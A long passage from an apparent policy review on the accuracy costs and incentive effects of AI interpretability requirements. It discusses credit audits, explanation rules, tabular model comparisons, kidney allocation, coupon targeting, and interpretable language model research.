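The test may also overstate how much accuracy simplicity sacrifices, because "simple" meant five variables. A linear model that used all the variables had an error of 0.0959, less than 3 per cent above that of the trees. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from dropping variables rather than from giving up a black box. A formula with 518 terms would not be easy to read, but a readable model with more than five variables might lose less accuracy. Blattner and colleagues report that audits still did better when they allowed more variables.

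In a second test, the regulator cared only about losses in a recession. The researchers added 50,000 people whose card applications lenders had recently rejected, and assumed all would default in bad times and none in good times. The error in bad times was 0.1752 for the regulator's simple model, 0.1564 with the general tool and 0.1555 with the targeted one. Choosing the right tool mattered much less here because the variables that predict default in general also identify the people most at risk in a recession.

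No lender took part in either test. The researchers calculated what a lender would do if it obeyed the audit exactly as their theory predicts, so the results show what the policies could achieve with real data, not whether lenders would comply. The results are evidence against a rule that allows only very simple models, but not against interpretability requirements in general, since the audit is itself a duty to explain and the unrestricted lender had the widest approval gap. Canada's guideline for banks, which doesn't prohibit any type of model, is closer to the audit than to the ban.

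### Why customers might prefer a partial explanation

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, study explanations given to customers. In their model, two firms sell a product that depends on AI, such as loans or insurance. Customers like having explanations, much as they like good service, but nobody uses the explanations to catch misconduct.

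Mohammadi and colleagues' 2022 working paper sets out an earlier version in detail. A policymaker moves first and sets a depth of explanation between 0 (none) and 1 (full). For instance, a shallow explanation of a refused loan might cover two of the eight characteristics that counted, and a deeper one six. If the rule is mandatory, both firms must explain to that depth, and if it is optional, each decides whether to explain at all. The firms then choose their quality, which may include the accuracy of the AI, and after that their prices. Finally, each customer buys from the firm that offers the greater benefit:

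benefit = taste for quality × quality − price − t × (1 − depth) × mismatch

Mismatch is how poorly a firm's style of explanation suits the customer, and t is how much customers mind. One borrower may want to know which facts counted against her, while another may want to know what she would have to change. If the firms explain in different ways, each attracts the customers who like its style and can charge them a little more. Deeper explanations reduce the last term for everyone, so the firms become more alike and have to compete harder on price.

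A duty of full explanation can hurt the customers it is meant to help, according to Davis in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*. Customers gain from lower prices, but the firms have less reason to spend money on quality. Customers may be better off if one or both firms give less than full explanations and offer a better product instead.

The working paper describes more drastic harm. Under a mandatory rule, deep explanations can push prices so low that the firms cannot recover what they spent on quality and leave the market. It finds that full explanation is safe only when t, which measures how much customers mind a mismatch, multiplied by the cost of quality is below 4/9. That threshold is hard to accept, because full explanation leaves no mismatch. The term containing t is then zero, so t shouldn't affect whether firms survive. The published version's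 argument about quality is more plausible.

Optional rules can avoid the problem because they let the firms stay different. In one case from the working paper, the firm with the better product offers explanations and improves its quality further, while its rival does neither and charges less. Customers who care about explanations can then buy them without the others having to pay for them. Without any rule, firms may settle on partial explanations even though explaining costs them nothing.

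In the published version of their paper, Mohammadi and colleagues model a policymaker who cares only about consumers, and conclude that flexible rules do better than both full transparency and no regulation. In the working paper, where the policymaker also counts firms' profits, a mandatory rule at a well-chosen depth of explanation generally does at least as well as an optional one. Whether flexible rules do better therefore depends partly on whose welfare the policymaker counts.

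The working paper also assumes that explaining is free and does not reduce accuracy, so the harm comes from neither of the problems that opponents usually mention. But it leaves out the main legal reason for explaining a refusal. A borrower who learns that the bank relied on a debt she has already repaid can have the mistake corrected, which helps her much more than a pleasant explanation.

The result counts against a duty to explain everything to customers, but neither American nor European law imposes such a duty. Both require something closer to the partial explanations that the model supports. The model does not cover explanations to a regulator, because these do not win customers for competing firms.

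### When audits make firms hide

*From Black Box to Glass Box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025) models a firm that decides how explainable its system will be, knowing that a regulator may audit it. The system may break the rules without the firm's knowledge, as when a pricing algorithm learns to keep prices high alongside a competitor's. Explainability helps the firm find and fix such behaviour, but it may also help an auditor prove it.

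Lambin and Raizonville's 2022 working paper gives the details. The firm chooses a level of explainability, x, and a probability p that its system complies with the rules. At the same time, the regulator chooses how often to audit, m. Neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The firm tries to minimise

C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

C is the cost of making the system more or less explainable than it would be without regulation, including any loss of accuracy. Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises. The rest is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct, the chance of an audit, the chance η that the audit detects the misconduct, and the fine F. The regulator weighs the harm from undetected misconduct against the cost of auditing.

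If explainability has no effect on audit effectiveness (η), the threat of an audit always leads the firm to invest in explainability, because that is a cheaper way to avoid the fine. If explainability makes audits much more effective, the firm may do better by making its system harder to understand than it would with no regulation. The outcome depends on whether explainability does more to lower compliance costs or to raise the risk of being caught.

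For one set of cost curves, the working paper shows that the firm invests exactly when b ≤ η³KF/4, where b is how much the auditors' success rate rises with each unit of explainability, η is their success rate with the unmodified system, K is the harm from misconduct, and F is the fine. With K at 1 and F at 4, the limit on b is η³. If auditors catch half of all misconduct in the unmodified system, the firm will invest only if an extra 0.1 units of explainability raises their success rate by 1.25 percentage points or less. If they already catch 80 per cent, the limit is about 5 points, and doubling the fine doubles both limits.

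Audits are most likely to backfire where auditors are weak and depend on the firm's own explanations. In the extreme case, auditors can detect nothing in an ordinary black box. The firm then has no reason to invest in explainability or compliance, and the regulator has no reason to audit. Lambin and Raizonville suggest a minimum standard of explainability for such cases. They acknowledge that regulators would first have to define and measure explainability, which is difficult.

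If firms must disclose how explainable their systems are before the regulator decides whom to audit, the effect depends on how much explainability helps an audit succeed. When explainability makes no difference, disclosure helps, because a firm that invests in explainability shows that it probably complies, and the regulator can audit it less. But if explainable systems are much easier to audit, the regulator may audit them more often because it expects those audits to succeed. Firms that foresee this will invest less in explainability. Lambin and Raizonville therefore recommend that regulators commit to not singling out the firms that are easiest to inspect.

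They also note that firms would have much stronger incentives to explain if they had to prove their innocence. In their model, the regulator has to prove misconduct, so a firm benefits when nobody can tell what its system did. Requiring the firm to explain, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, removes some of that benefit.

These results are evidence against relying on audits without a minimum standard when auditors can't understand the systems they examine. They support a duty to make systems explainable to regulators, because society benefits from both the firm's own checks and the auditor's, while a more effective audit is against the firm's interests. The model doesn't cover a duty to give customers reasons unless those reasons also help auditors.

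### Accidents, learning and falling costs

None of the three models fits the asthma case well. In Blattner and colleagues' model, the danger comes from a conflict of aims, but the researchers who built the pneumonia model shared the hospitals' aims, and the danger came from something they didn't know about their data. Blattner and colleagues also assume that the regulator already knows the true risks, so it would never need to read a model to discover such a fault. Lambin and Raizonville come closer, since their firm can break the rules unknowingly. But their audits all take place before the product goes into wide use, so they would miss a self-driving car that later fails at a new kind of roadworks.

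The models also describe a single round of decisions, so they leave out what lenders learn over time. A lender that has to explain its refusals might notice errors and build a better lending model the following year. That would fit the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed rules can prompt innovations that pay for themselves. The lender might equally learn to write explanations that satisfy an auditor but reveal little.

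Cheaper explanations would affect the models' results differently. If better tools let people read larger models, a ban on complex models would reduce accuracy less, but audits would also miss less. In their working paper, Mohammadi and colleagues already treat explanation as free and still find that too much can do harm. In Lambin and Raizonville's model, lower costs would lead a firm that already wants to be explainable to invest more. A firm that gains from hiding would still refuse, because it is avoiding the risk of a fine, not the price of the tools.

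The economic models cannot determine how much accuracy firms usually lose when they give up black-box algorithms. The credit-bureau test measures the loss for only one market and five variables. Losses in other cases, such as the profit a retailer loses when it is limited to readable rules, must be measured separately.

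## The accuracy cost of interpretable models in prediction tasks

Opponents of interpretability requirements often assume that interpretable models predict less accurately than black boxes. Cynthia Rudin argues that the loss of accuracy is usually close to zero in high-stakes decisions, and that belief in it leads developers to build unnecessary black boxes. Recent comparisons support a position between these two. The loss is usually small when the data fit in a table, as loan records do, but even a small loss can matter a great deal to the people it affects.

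### Why a simple model might predict as well

Rudin starts from the observation that many different models often predict almost equally well. Suppose a bank's best model is wrong about 10 per cent of borrowers, and the bank would accept a model up to one percentage point worse. Every model that is wrong about 11 per cent or fewer then belongs to what researchers call the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If f* is the best model, another model f belongs to the set when

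error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε

where ε is the extra error the bank will tolerate.

The set can be large because whether someone repays depends partly on later events, such as illness or redundancy, which no model can predict from an application. Beyond a certain point, a more complex model therefore predicts no better. The facts in an application also overlap, so a model that uses total debt may make nearly the same predictions as one that uses monthly repayments. If thousands of models are about equally good, Rudin reasons, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. Researchers can estimate the chances before searching for one by calculating the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models under consideration that fall within the set.

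Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, share some of Rudin's concerns but think this argument is weaker than it sounds. Nothing guarantees that the set of equally good models is large, or that a large set contains a simple model. A thousand equally good neural networks would not help a loan officer who needs a model they can understand. Decision trees and similar models also become unreadable as they grow, and a tree might need thousands of branches to match the black box. Even if a good simple model exists, a developer may not find it in time. Finding the best possible decision tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem.

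The argument also depends on the size of ε. If this tolerance is large enough, the set contains a simple model for every task. Someone who calls a simple model "about as good" has therefore decided how much extra error is acceptable, and a hospital may choose a different limit from a shop.

### Comparisons on tables of data

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured the accuracy gap on public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an email is spam or a patient has diabetes. They trained four kinds of black box, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, and also fitted an additive model with one curve for each characteristic. They trained each model on three quarters of a dataset, used it to predict outcomes for the rest, and repeated this 20 times with different splits.

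They scored the models by AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve shows how many true cases a model catches, and how many false alarms it raises, as the cut-off for a positive result changes. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with diabetes than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

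The black-box models averaged an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for the additive model and 0.883 for a linear model, which gives each characteristic a single fixed weight. Out of 1,000 pairs, each with one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't, the black boxes would put about 83 in the wrong order and the additive model about 100. The additive model's AUC is only 0.017 lower, but it makes about a fifth more ranking errors.

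The real loss of accuracy may be somewhat larger, because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box and a developer would pick the best one for each dataset. Selbæk and Hammer also did not test newer black boxes such as TabPFN, a model pretrained on a very large number of tables.

Most of the gap comes from interactions, where the effect of one characteristic depends on another. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of bicycle hire. On working days, rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes, and on days off they have one broad peak around midday. An ordinary additive model has a single curve for the hour of the day, so it averages the two patterns. Developers can add terms for pairs of characteristics, but then no single plot shows the effect of the hour.

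The paper proposes a model that draws one curve for working days and another for days off, on the same plot. For bicycle hire, this closed 83 per cent of the gap in error between the ordinary additive model and one with paired terms. Across 24 datasets, the new model never did worse than the ordinary model, and it matched or beat the paired-term model on more than half. It needed about eight extra curves. In a small study, 25 people answered questions more accurately from its plots than from the heatmaps used to show paired terms. Some of the accuracy gap measured today may therefore disappear as readable models improve.

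Readable models differ a great deal in accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods of predicting numbers on 137 datasets, and seven methods of answering yes-or-no questions on 79 others. It included no black boxes, so its results don't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. When the task was to predict a number, additive models built by boosting did best. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, came close behind. Ordinary linear models ranked near the bottom, so a study that compares a black box only with linear regression will overstate the accuracy lost to interpretability.

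The boosted additive models had a slight lead on yes-or-no questions, but most of the others performed too similarly to rank reliably. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the best method from features of the dataset, such as its size and how much the two classes overlap, but mostly failed. A developer who wants a readable model for approving loans therefore has to build several and compare them.

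Some readable models also take much longer to compute. The usual method for building a decision tree chooses the best first question, then the best question for each resulting group, without revisiting earlier choices. A newer method searches for the best small tree as a whole. It took roughly 100 times as long, and its trees were considerably smaller and predicted almost as well.

An ordinary decision tree is already readable, so the extra training time serves only to make the model more compact. That time is also short in absolute terms, since Billa and colleagues gave each final model at most five minutes to train on one processor core. Crook and colleagues are right that the search could become impractical on large problems, but on many ordinary tables it takes very little computation.

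### What a small loss means for kidneys

Nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. Coordinators normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while they work down the list. They can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of order, which may save it but bypasses people higher on the list.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that advises coordinators when to offer a kidney out of the normal order. Its models estimate the probability p that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. An ordinary accuracy score would treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so the paper uses a measure called decision cost, which weights them differently. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order adds 1, because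 the kidney may go to waste. Moving an easy-to-place kidney out of order adds 0.5, because it is unfair to the patients at the front of the list. Correct decisions add 0.

These penalties also determine when the system recommends leaving the normal order. The expected penalty is 1 − p for keeping the order and 0.5p for leaving it. The two are equal when p is two thirds, so the system recommends leaving when p is lower than that.

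The system has two readable parts, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a larger collection of trees. Each rule comes with a range that probably contains p, and it settles a case only if the whole range is above or below two thirds. When neither part settles the case, or their answers conflict, the kidney should go to a human expert. In the study, a black box made of many decision trees stood in for the expert. The researchers tested the system on records of 21,574 kidneys.

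| How the system reached its decision | Share of kidneys | Average cost, black box alone | Average cost, readable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readable parts agreed | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Only the tree was confident | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 |
| Only the rule set was confident | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| Passed to the black box | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.131 | 0.143 |

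Readable rules settled 93.5 per cent of cases, and the average decision cost rose by 9.1 per cent. Where both parts agreed, the rules did almost as well as the black box. About two thirds of the extra cost came from the 14 per cent of kidneys on which only one part was confident, many of them of middling quality. If the system passed those to the black box too, readable rules would still settle 79 per cent of cases, and the cost would rise by only about 3 per cent. A developer can therefore combine the two kinds of model and choose how much accuracy to give up.

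The readable system was 80.2 per cent accurate, compared with 81.5 per cent for the black box, a gap many people would consider small. The test records included 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that went to waste. The black box would have flagged 2,079 of them for faster placement and the readable system 1,920, which is 159 fewer. No coordinator has used either system, so nobody knows how many of those 159 would have reached a patient.

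The scores also assume that past practice was correct, an assumption that researchers could question because the rules were readable. Pollack and colleagues asked an AI agent to compare 113 of the rules with medical research. The agent proposed reversing eight, six of them because they sent kidneys with acute injury out of the normal order. Coordinators had struggled to place such kidneys, but recent studies suggest that they do not necessarily fail sooner after a transplant. Clinicians have yet to review these proposals properly. If the agent is right, a model can score well by reproducing outdated practice, and some of the black box's advantage may come from reproducing it more exactly.

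### A coupon rule that fits in one sentence

In the hospital example, the loss is measured in kidneys, but a retailer can measure it in money. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, used data from an American shop that sold mainly electronics. Before December 2003, the shop mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers. Zhang asked how much profit the shop would lose if it had to choose coupon recipients by a rule that a sales assistant could say aloud.

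The shop needs to predict whose spending a coupon will increase, and by how much, rather than just who will buy, since many people would buy without one. Zhang assumed that the shop keeps 45 cents of every dollar in sales and pays 37 cents to post a coupon, so a coupon is worth sending only if it raises a customer's spending by more than 82 cents.

Because the shop assigned coupons at random, Zhang could also estimate the profit from rules it never used. For any rule, some customers happened to receive the treatment it would have given them. Each customer had a one-in-two chance of a coupon, so Zhang counted these customers' results twice to estimate the total for everyone. Zhang built the rules and models on 80 per cent of the customers and measured profits on the rest.

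A readable rule in this study joins a few conditions with "and", "or" or "either but not both". With 50 facts about each customer, each divided into three levels, 243 million rules with three conditions would be possible. Instead of checking them all, Zhang's program found the best single condition, then the best one to add, and so on. This took about a minute for a rule with ten conditions, while checking every three-condition rule would have taken more than three weeks. The quick search can miss the best rule, so the results may overstate how much accuracy is lost by using simple rules.

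The program chose a rule that sends a coupon to customers who bought a lot at Christmas in the past two years but did not spend heavily in spring, and to those who spent little during last year's holiday promotion.

| How the shop chooses who gets a coupon | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained to maximise profit | $3.03 |
| Three-condition rule, fitted directly to the data | $2.80 |
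| Large collection of decision trees | $2.78 |
| Linear model | $2.70 |
| Three-condition rule, simplified from the neural network | $2.59 |
| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 |

The readable rule earned 23 cents (7.5 per cent) less per customer than the neural network. Its gain over sending everyone a coupon was 62 per cent of the network's, and it did slightly better than another black-box method. Each method would have sent coupons to about 18 per cent of customers, but only around a third of those customers were the same.

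The 23-cent figure is uncertain. Only 3.6 per cent of customers bought anything that December, so profits vary a lot by chance, and the difference between the network and rules with three or more conditions was not statistically significant. Zhang also chose the neural network because it did best of several black boxes on the test customers, which probably overstates its performance a little. Three conditions are a much tighter limit than most readable models face. The simple models in the credit-bureau test could use five variables, and an additive model can use all the variables.

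Fitting a rule directly to the data earned 21 cents more than training the network first and then finding a rule to imitate it. Zhang explains that a rule fitted to imitate the network also copies its mistakes, while direct fitting optimises only for profit. The comparison was slightly uneven because the imitation method had to split its training data between the network and the rule. But the reasoning applies beyond this test and favours developers who plan for a readable model from the start.

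### When a fine costs less than complying

Zhang also asks whether a firm would obey a law that required such a rule. With 10 million customers, a loss of 23 cents each comes to $2.3 million for one month's promotion. For a smaller firm, the maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million, which Zhang treats as $20 million. If the firm thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being fined, its expected penalty is $2 million, so it would save $300,000 by breaking the law. A regulator could reverse this by raising the chance of a fine above 11.5 per cent, or by raising the fine.

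The calculation shows how accuracy costs and enforcement interact, but it doesn't show that real firms gain by ignoring the GDPR. Zhang compares a monthly loss with a single fine and doesn't say what period the 10 per cent covers. Zhang also multiplies the loss by twelve to get $27.6 million a year, although the data come from December, when people shop more than usual. The most such a firm could pay is €20 million, so a typical fine would be smaller.

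The calculation is also based on a stricter standard than the law requires. A $10 coupon hardly has the serious effects that trigger the GDPR's right to an explanation, and even for a credit decision a counterfactual may be enough, so a firm could keep its neural network. Zhang acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what the right requires and chose one-sentence rules as a cautious way to comply. The $2.3 million is therefore best read as the cost of meeting an unusually demanding standard.

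### Images, text and changing data

Each column in a table, such as income or age, already means something to a person, but a single pixel in a photograph means almost nothing. A dog in a photograph is recognizable from the arrangement of thousands of pixels, so a readable model that works directly on pixels has no meaningful facts to put in its rules.

Researchers tried for decades to define features by hand, for example by writing programs that detect edges and textures. Crook and colleagues point out that these programs never performed well enough on difficult image and language tasks, and that neural networks overtook them by finding their own features. People can recognise a dog at once, but they can't write down which patterns of pixels make it a dog. Language models are an even clearer example, because their fluency seems to depend on patterns too numerous and subtle for anyone to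 list.

Rudin doubts that these "hidden patterns" are often real. She argues that black boxes frequently exploit accidental features of the training data, and that a skilled researcher could build an interpretable model that captures any pattern worth having. This is plausible for loan records, but the history of image recognition is strong evidence against it for photographs. Some image models explain a decision by showing similar training pictures, which helps a person check the result, but a neural network still determines which pictures count as similar.

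A model can also lose accuracy after testing if the data change. Billa and colleagues simulated this by holding back a quarter of the range of outcomes, such as the highest values, and testing models only on that quarter. Boosted additive models and symbolic regression stayed near the top of the ranking, while decision trees fell. The study included no black-box models, so it does not show whether interpretable models lose less accuracy than black boxes when data change.

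Readable models make it easier to see what might go out of date. One rule in the kidney system applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so readers can tell it will never apply to a new kidney. The coupon rule refers to last year's holiday promotion, and a manager would know to revise it after a year without one. A black box might depend on the same facts without anyone noticing, much as people could have missed the false pattern about asthma that the neural network for pneumonia patients had learned.

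### The work behind a readable model

Someone has to prepare the inputs for an interpretable model. In Zhang's data, 97 per cent of customers had spent nothing in past Novembers, so Zhang sorted November spending into none, low and high, with the line between low and high at $129.99. A neural network can find its own dividing lines from the raw figures. In the kidney system, one rule depended on whether the donor was shorter than 65 centimetres. A reader needs some medical knowledge to suspect that height matters here only because such donors are babies.

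A simple model can also confuse the people it is meant for. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, imagine a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "character" is too low. The rule is short, but the applicant can't know what "character" measures. The researchers asked volunteers to rate how well they understood each fact in two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about signs of smoking. From the ten most useful facts in each dataset, they kept the five that the volunteers understood best. They report that the models still predicted well, but a developer who follows this method has to survey people before training a model.

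Crook and colleagues add development time to the usual trade-off between performance and explainability. With a fixed amount of time, a team may have to sacrifice some of one for the other. With more time, it may improve both. This supports Rudin's advice to put more effort into interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, but it also means a study can find almost no loss of accuracy because experts spent months eliminating it. A small lender with one data analyst might not get the same result.

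They also want a fairer comparison. If one team spends six months refining an interpretable model, another should have six months to investigate a black box. Rudin does not consider what the second team might learn.

### Keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards

Post hoc explanations seem to avoid any loss of accuracy, since the developer keeps the black box, but Rudin objects that they can misdescribe the model. For example, some methods produce a heatmap of the parts of a photograph that mattered most. The heatmap for "wolf" may look almost the same as the one for "flute", so it shows little about why the model chose "wolf".

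Crook and colleagues reply that some methods are more faithful than others and that researchers can test them. They cite Adebayo and colleagues, who checked whether heatmaps depend on what a model has learned and found that only some methods passed. Failing is a good reason to reject a method, though passing doesn't prove that its explanations are accurate. An incomplete explanation can also be useful. If a heatmap shows that a model recognises wolves by the snow behind them, engineers have found a fault even if they can't explain the rest of the model's behaviour.

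Selbæk and Hammer tested how well such explanations capture a black box's predictions. They took common methods that describe the effect of each characteristic, added up the effects, and compared the totals with the predictions. The best method, SHAP, which divides a prediction among characteristics much as in the loan example, accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the predictions. Another popular method, LIME, accounted for 54 per cent, partly because it understates the size of each effect.

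These explanations mostly leave out interactions between characteristics, which are also what made the black boxes more accurate than the additive model. Selbæk and Hammer show that when characteristics are unrelated to one another, explaining a black box with one curve per characteristic loses as much information as fitting an additive model would. The black box can still use interactions to make better predictions, but the bank's staff and customers get no explanation of them.

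Counterfactuals avoid this problem because they come from running the full model, so a bank whose only duty is to explain refusals to applicants has little reason to give up a more accurate black box. A hospital that wants to find dangerous patterns in a model before using it has a stronger reason to accept a small loss of accuracy, because a counterfactual for one patient is unlikely to reveal a mistake about a whole group.

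## The cost of making language models interpretable

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The small losses of accuracy measured on tables are a poor guide to how much accuracy an interpretable language model would lose, because text has no ready-made columns. The model converts a string of tokens into long lists of numbers using billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Researchers have no agreed list of the features those numbers represent.

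Because a credit model does only one job, researchers can count how many more borrowers a simpler version misjudges. A language model does thousands of jobs, and its developers can often make up for a less efficient design by using more computing power (compute). Researchers therefore ask how much worse an interpretable language model performs with the same compute, or how much more compute it needs to perform equally well.

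Developers can design a language model to be interpretable from the start, or they can train an ordinary one and study it afterwards. An interpretable design may weaken the model or make it more expensive to train. Studying a finished model doesn't affect its performance, but it takes compute and skilled labour, and it may explain only part of what the model does.

### Removing most of the connections

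An ordinary neural network is hard to follow partly because each neuron, a unit that computes a single number, is connected to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with far fewer connections. Each connection has a weight, which sets its strength. After every training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

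The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still perform it when they froze everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects that a mark has appeared and another records whether it was single or double. A later part of the network copies that record to the end of the text.

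Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or, if the list sits inside another list, with two. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model leave out a bracket, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Supporters of safety by design want this kind of understanding because it let the researchers predict a failure from the way the model worked.

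Gao and colleagues estimate that their interpretable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If an ordinary frontier model cost $100 million to train, an interpretable model of the same ability would cost at least $10 billion by that estimate. The researchers also spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined closely, and they could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They do not expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. They hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and to look for the same patterns in larger ordinary models.

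Weight sparsity does seem to make models easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Giving the model a list of concepts

The company Guide Labs reports a much lower cost for Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that passes its predictions through named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues first had to create the list of concepts, as they describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Their software tagged millions of documents, merged hundreds of millions of tags into about 33,000 concepts, and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with those concepts.

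Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary network. Just before the output, an extra part called the concept module divides the network's internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts that emerged in training, and a remainder. The score of each possible next token is a sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose a model gives the word "antibiotics" a score of 10. Four points might come from the concept "bacterial infection", two from "prescription drugs", one from an unnamed concept and three from the remainder. A user can read these contributions like the points on a credit scorecard, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

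The sum is exact, but it does not explain how a network with billions of parameters determines how strongly each concept applies. Guide Labs' measure of how much of a prediction the concept module explains also includes the unnamed concepts, so the "antibiotics" example would score 70 per cent, although named concepts supply only 60 per cent.

Madsen and colleagues measured the penalty by training smaller models with and without the concept module, across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. They describe it as a small, fixed shift in the exponents of their scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's compute to its best size and performance. The module's share of the model also shrinks with scale, from about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters to 4 per cent of Steerling-8B, and they project less than 1 per cent for frontier models.

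Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the benchmark average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability, because less training would have lowered the score anyway. The pairs of smaller models are better evidence because the models in each pair differed only in the concept module. But even a small change in the scaling exponent could produce a gap that widens with each increase in compute, and nobody has checked this in frontier models. In August 2026, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* called Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model built to be interpretable, and the largest open models are more than a hundred times its size.

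Outside researchers have since examined Steerling-8B in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026). They set aside the unnamed concepts and found that predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of the named ones. This is good evidence that the model uses the named concepts to make predictions, but a person can't weigh 500 contributions to a single token. When the researchers let the model use only its 16 most active concepts, it predicted less well.

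A readable concept also does not guarantee that someone can fix a mistake. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested interventions inside Steerling-8B and an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and concluded that the interventions could not correct the models' errors, even though the models' internal representations were nearly perfect.

### A claimed match between readable and opaque models

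*The Standard Interpretable Model* (June 2026) makes a stronger claim than Guide Labs does. Barbiero and colleagues say that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design" and that their language models perform as well as equivalent opaque ones.

Their experiment used tiny models, with between 4 and 10 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens and a list of 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. A model that could use only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of the opaque model.

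The researchers then added a residual, a channel that carries whatever information the concepts miss. This closed most of the gap, but their best readable model was also larger than the opaque one, with 6.0 million parameters against 4.2 million. When they switched off its residual, perplexity rose to about the level of the concept-only model. Most of the fluency therefore came through the channel that people can't read, and "match" overstates the result.

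With this design, someone could still use the concepts to control a model without being able to explain everything it writes. In a similar model with an unrestricted residual, changing a concept had only about a third of its normal effect on the next token, because the residual absorbed the rest. The new design kept most of the effect, and switching on a group of related concepts more than doubled the probability of words associated with them.

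### Taking a finished model apart

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study finished models, faced a problem in 2023 because many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons.

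To separate the combinations, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It represents the numbers inside the language model using a few features from a very large dictionary, then tries to rebuild the original numbers from those features. Researchers or other AI models then name each feature after reading the passages that activate it. To find a circuit, researchers trace which features influence one another as the model produces an answer, and switch some off to check that the answer changes.

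Finding all the features in a frontier model would be extremely expensive. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and said that finding all of them with the same method would take far more compute than training the model. OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4 that year. When its researchers replaced the model's internal numbers with versions rebuilt from those features, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, so the features had missed much of the information GPT-4 relied on.

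Interpretability also takes a lot of labour. Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words. Its researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gao and colleagues add that this method does not fully explain attention, the mechanism by which a model selects earlier tokens to use. A plausible feature is also weak evidence by itself, since autoencoders can find such features even in networks with random, untrained weights.

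These results measure different things, and none gives the share of a frontier model's behaviour that anyone can explain. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

Interpretability findings also seldom change how developers build or use models. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) blame the field's reliance on small models and simple tasks, and the need of most methods for access to a model's weights, which companies usually keep private. Simpler methods can also work better. For instance, rewording the prompt or training the model a little further often changes its behaviour more effectively than adjusting its internal features.

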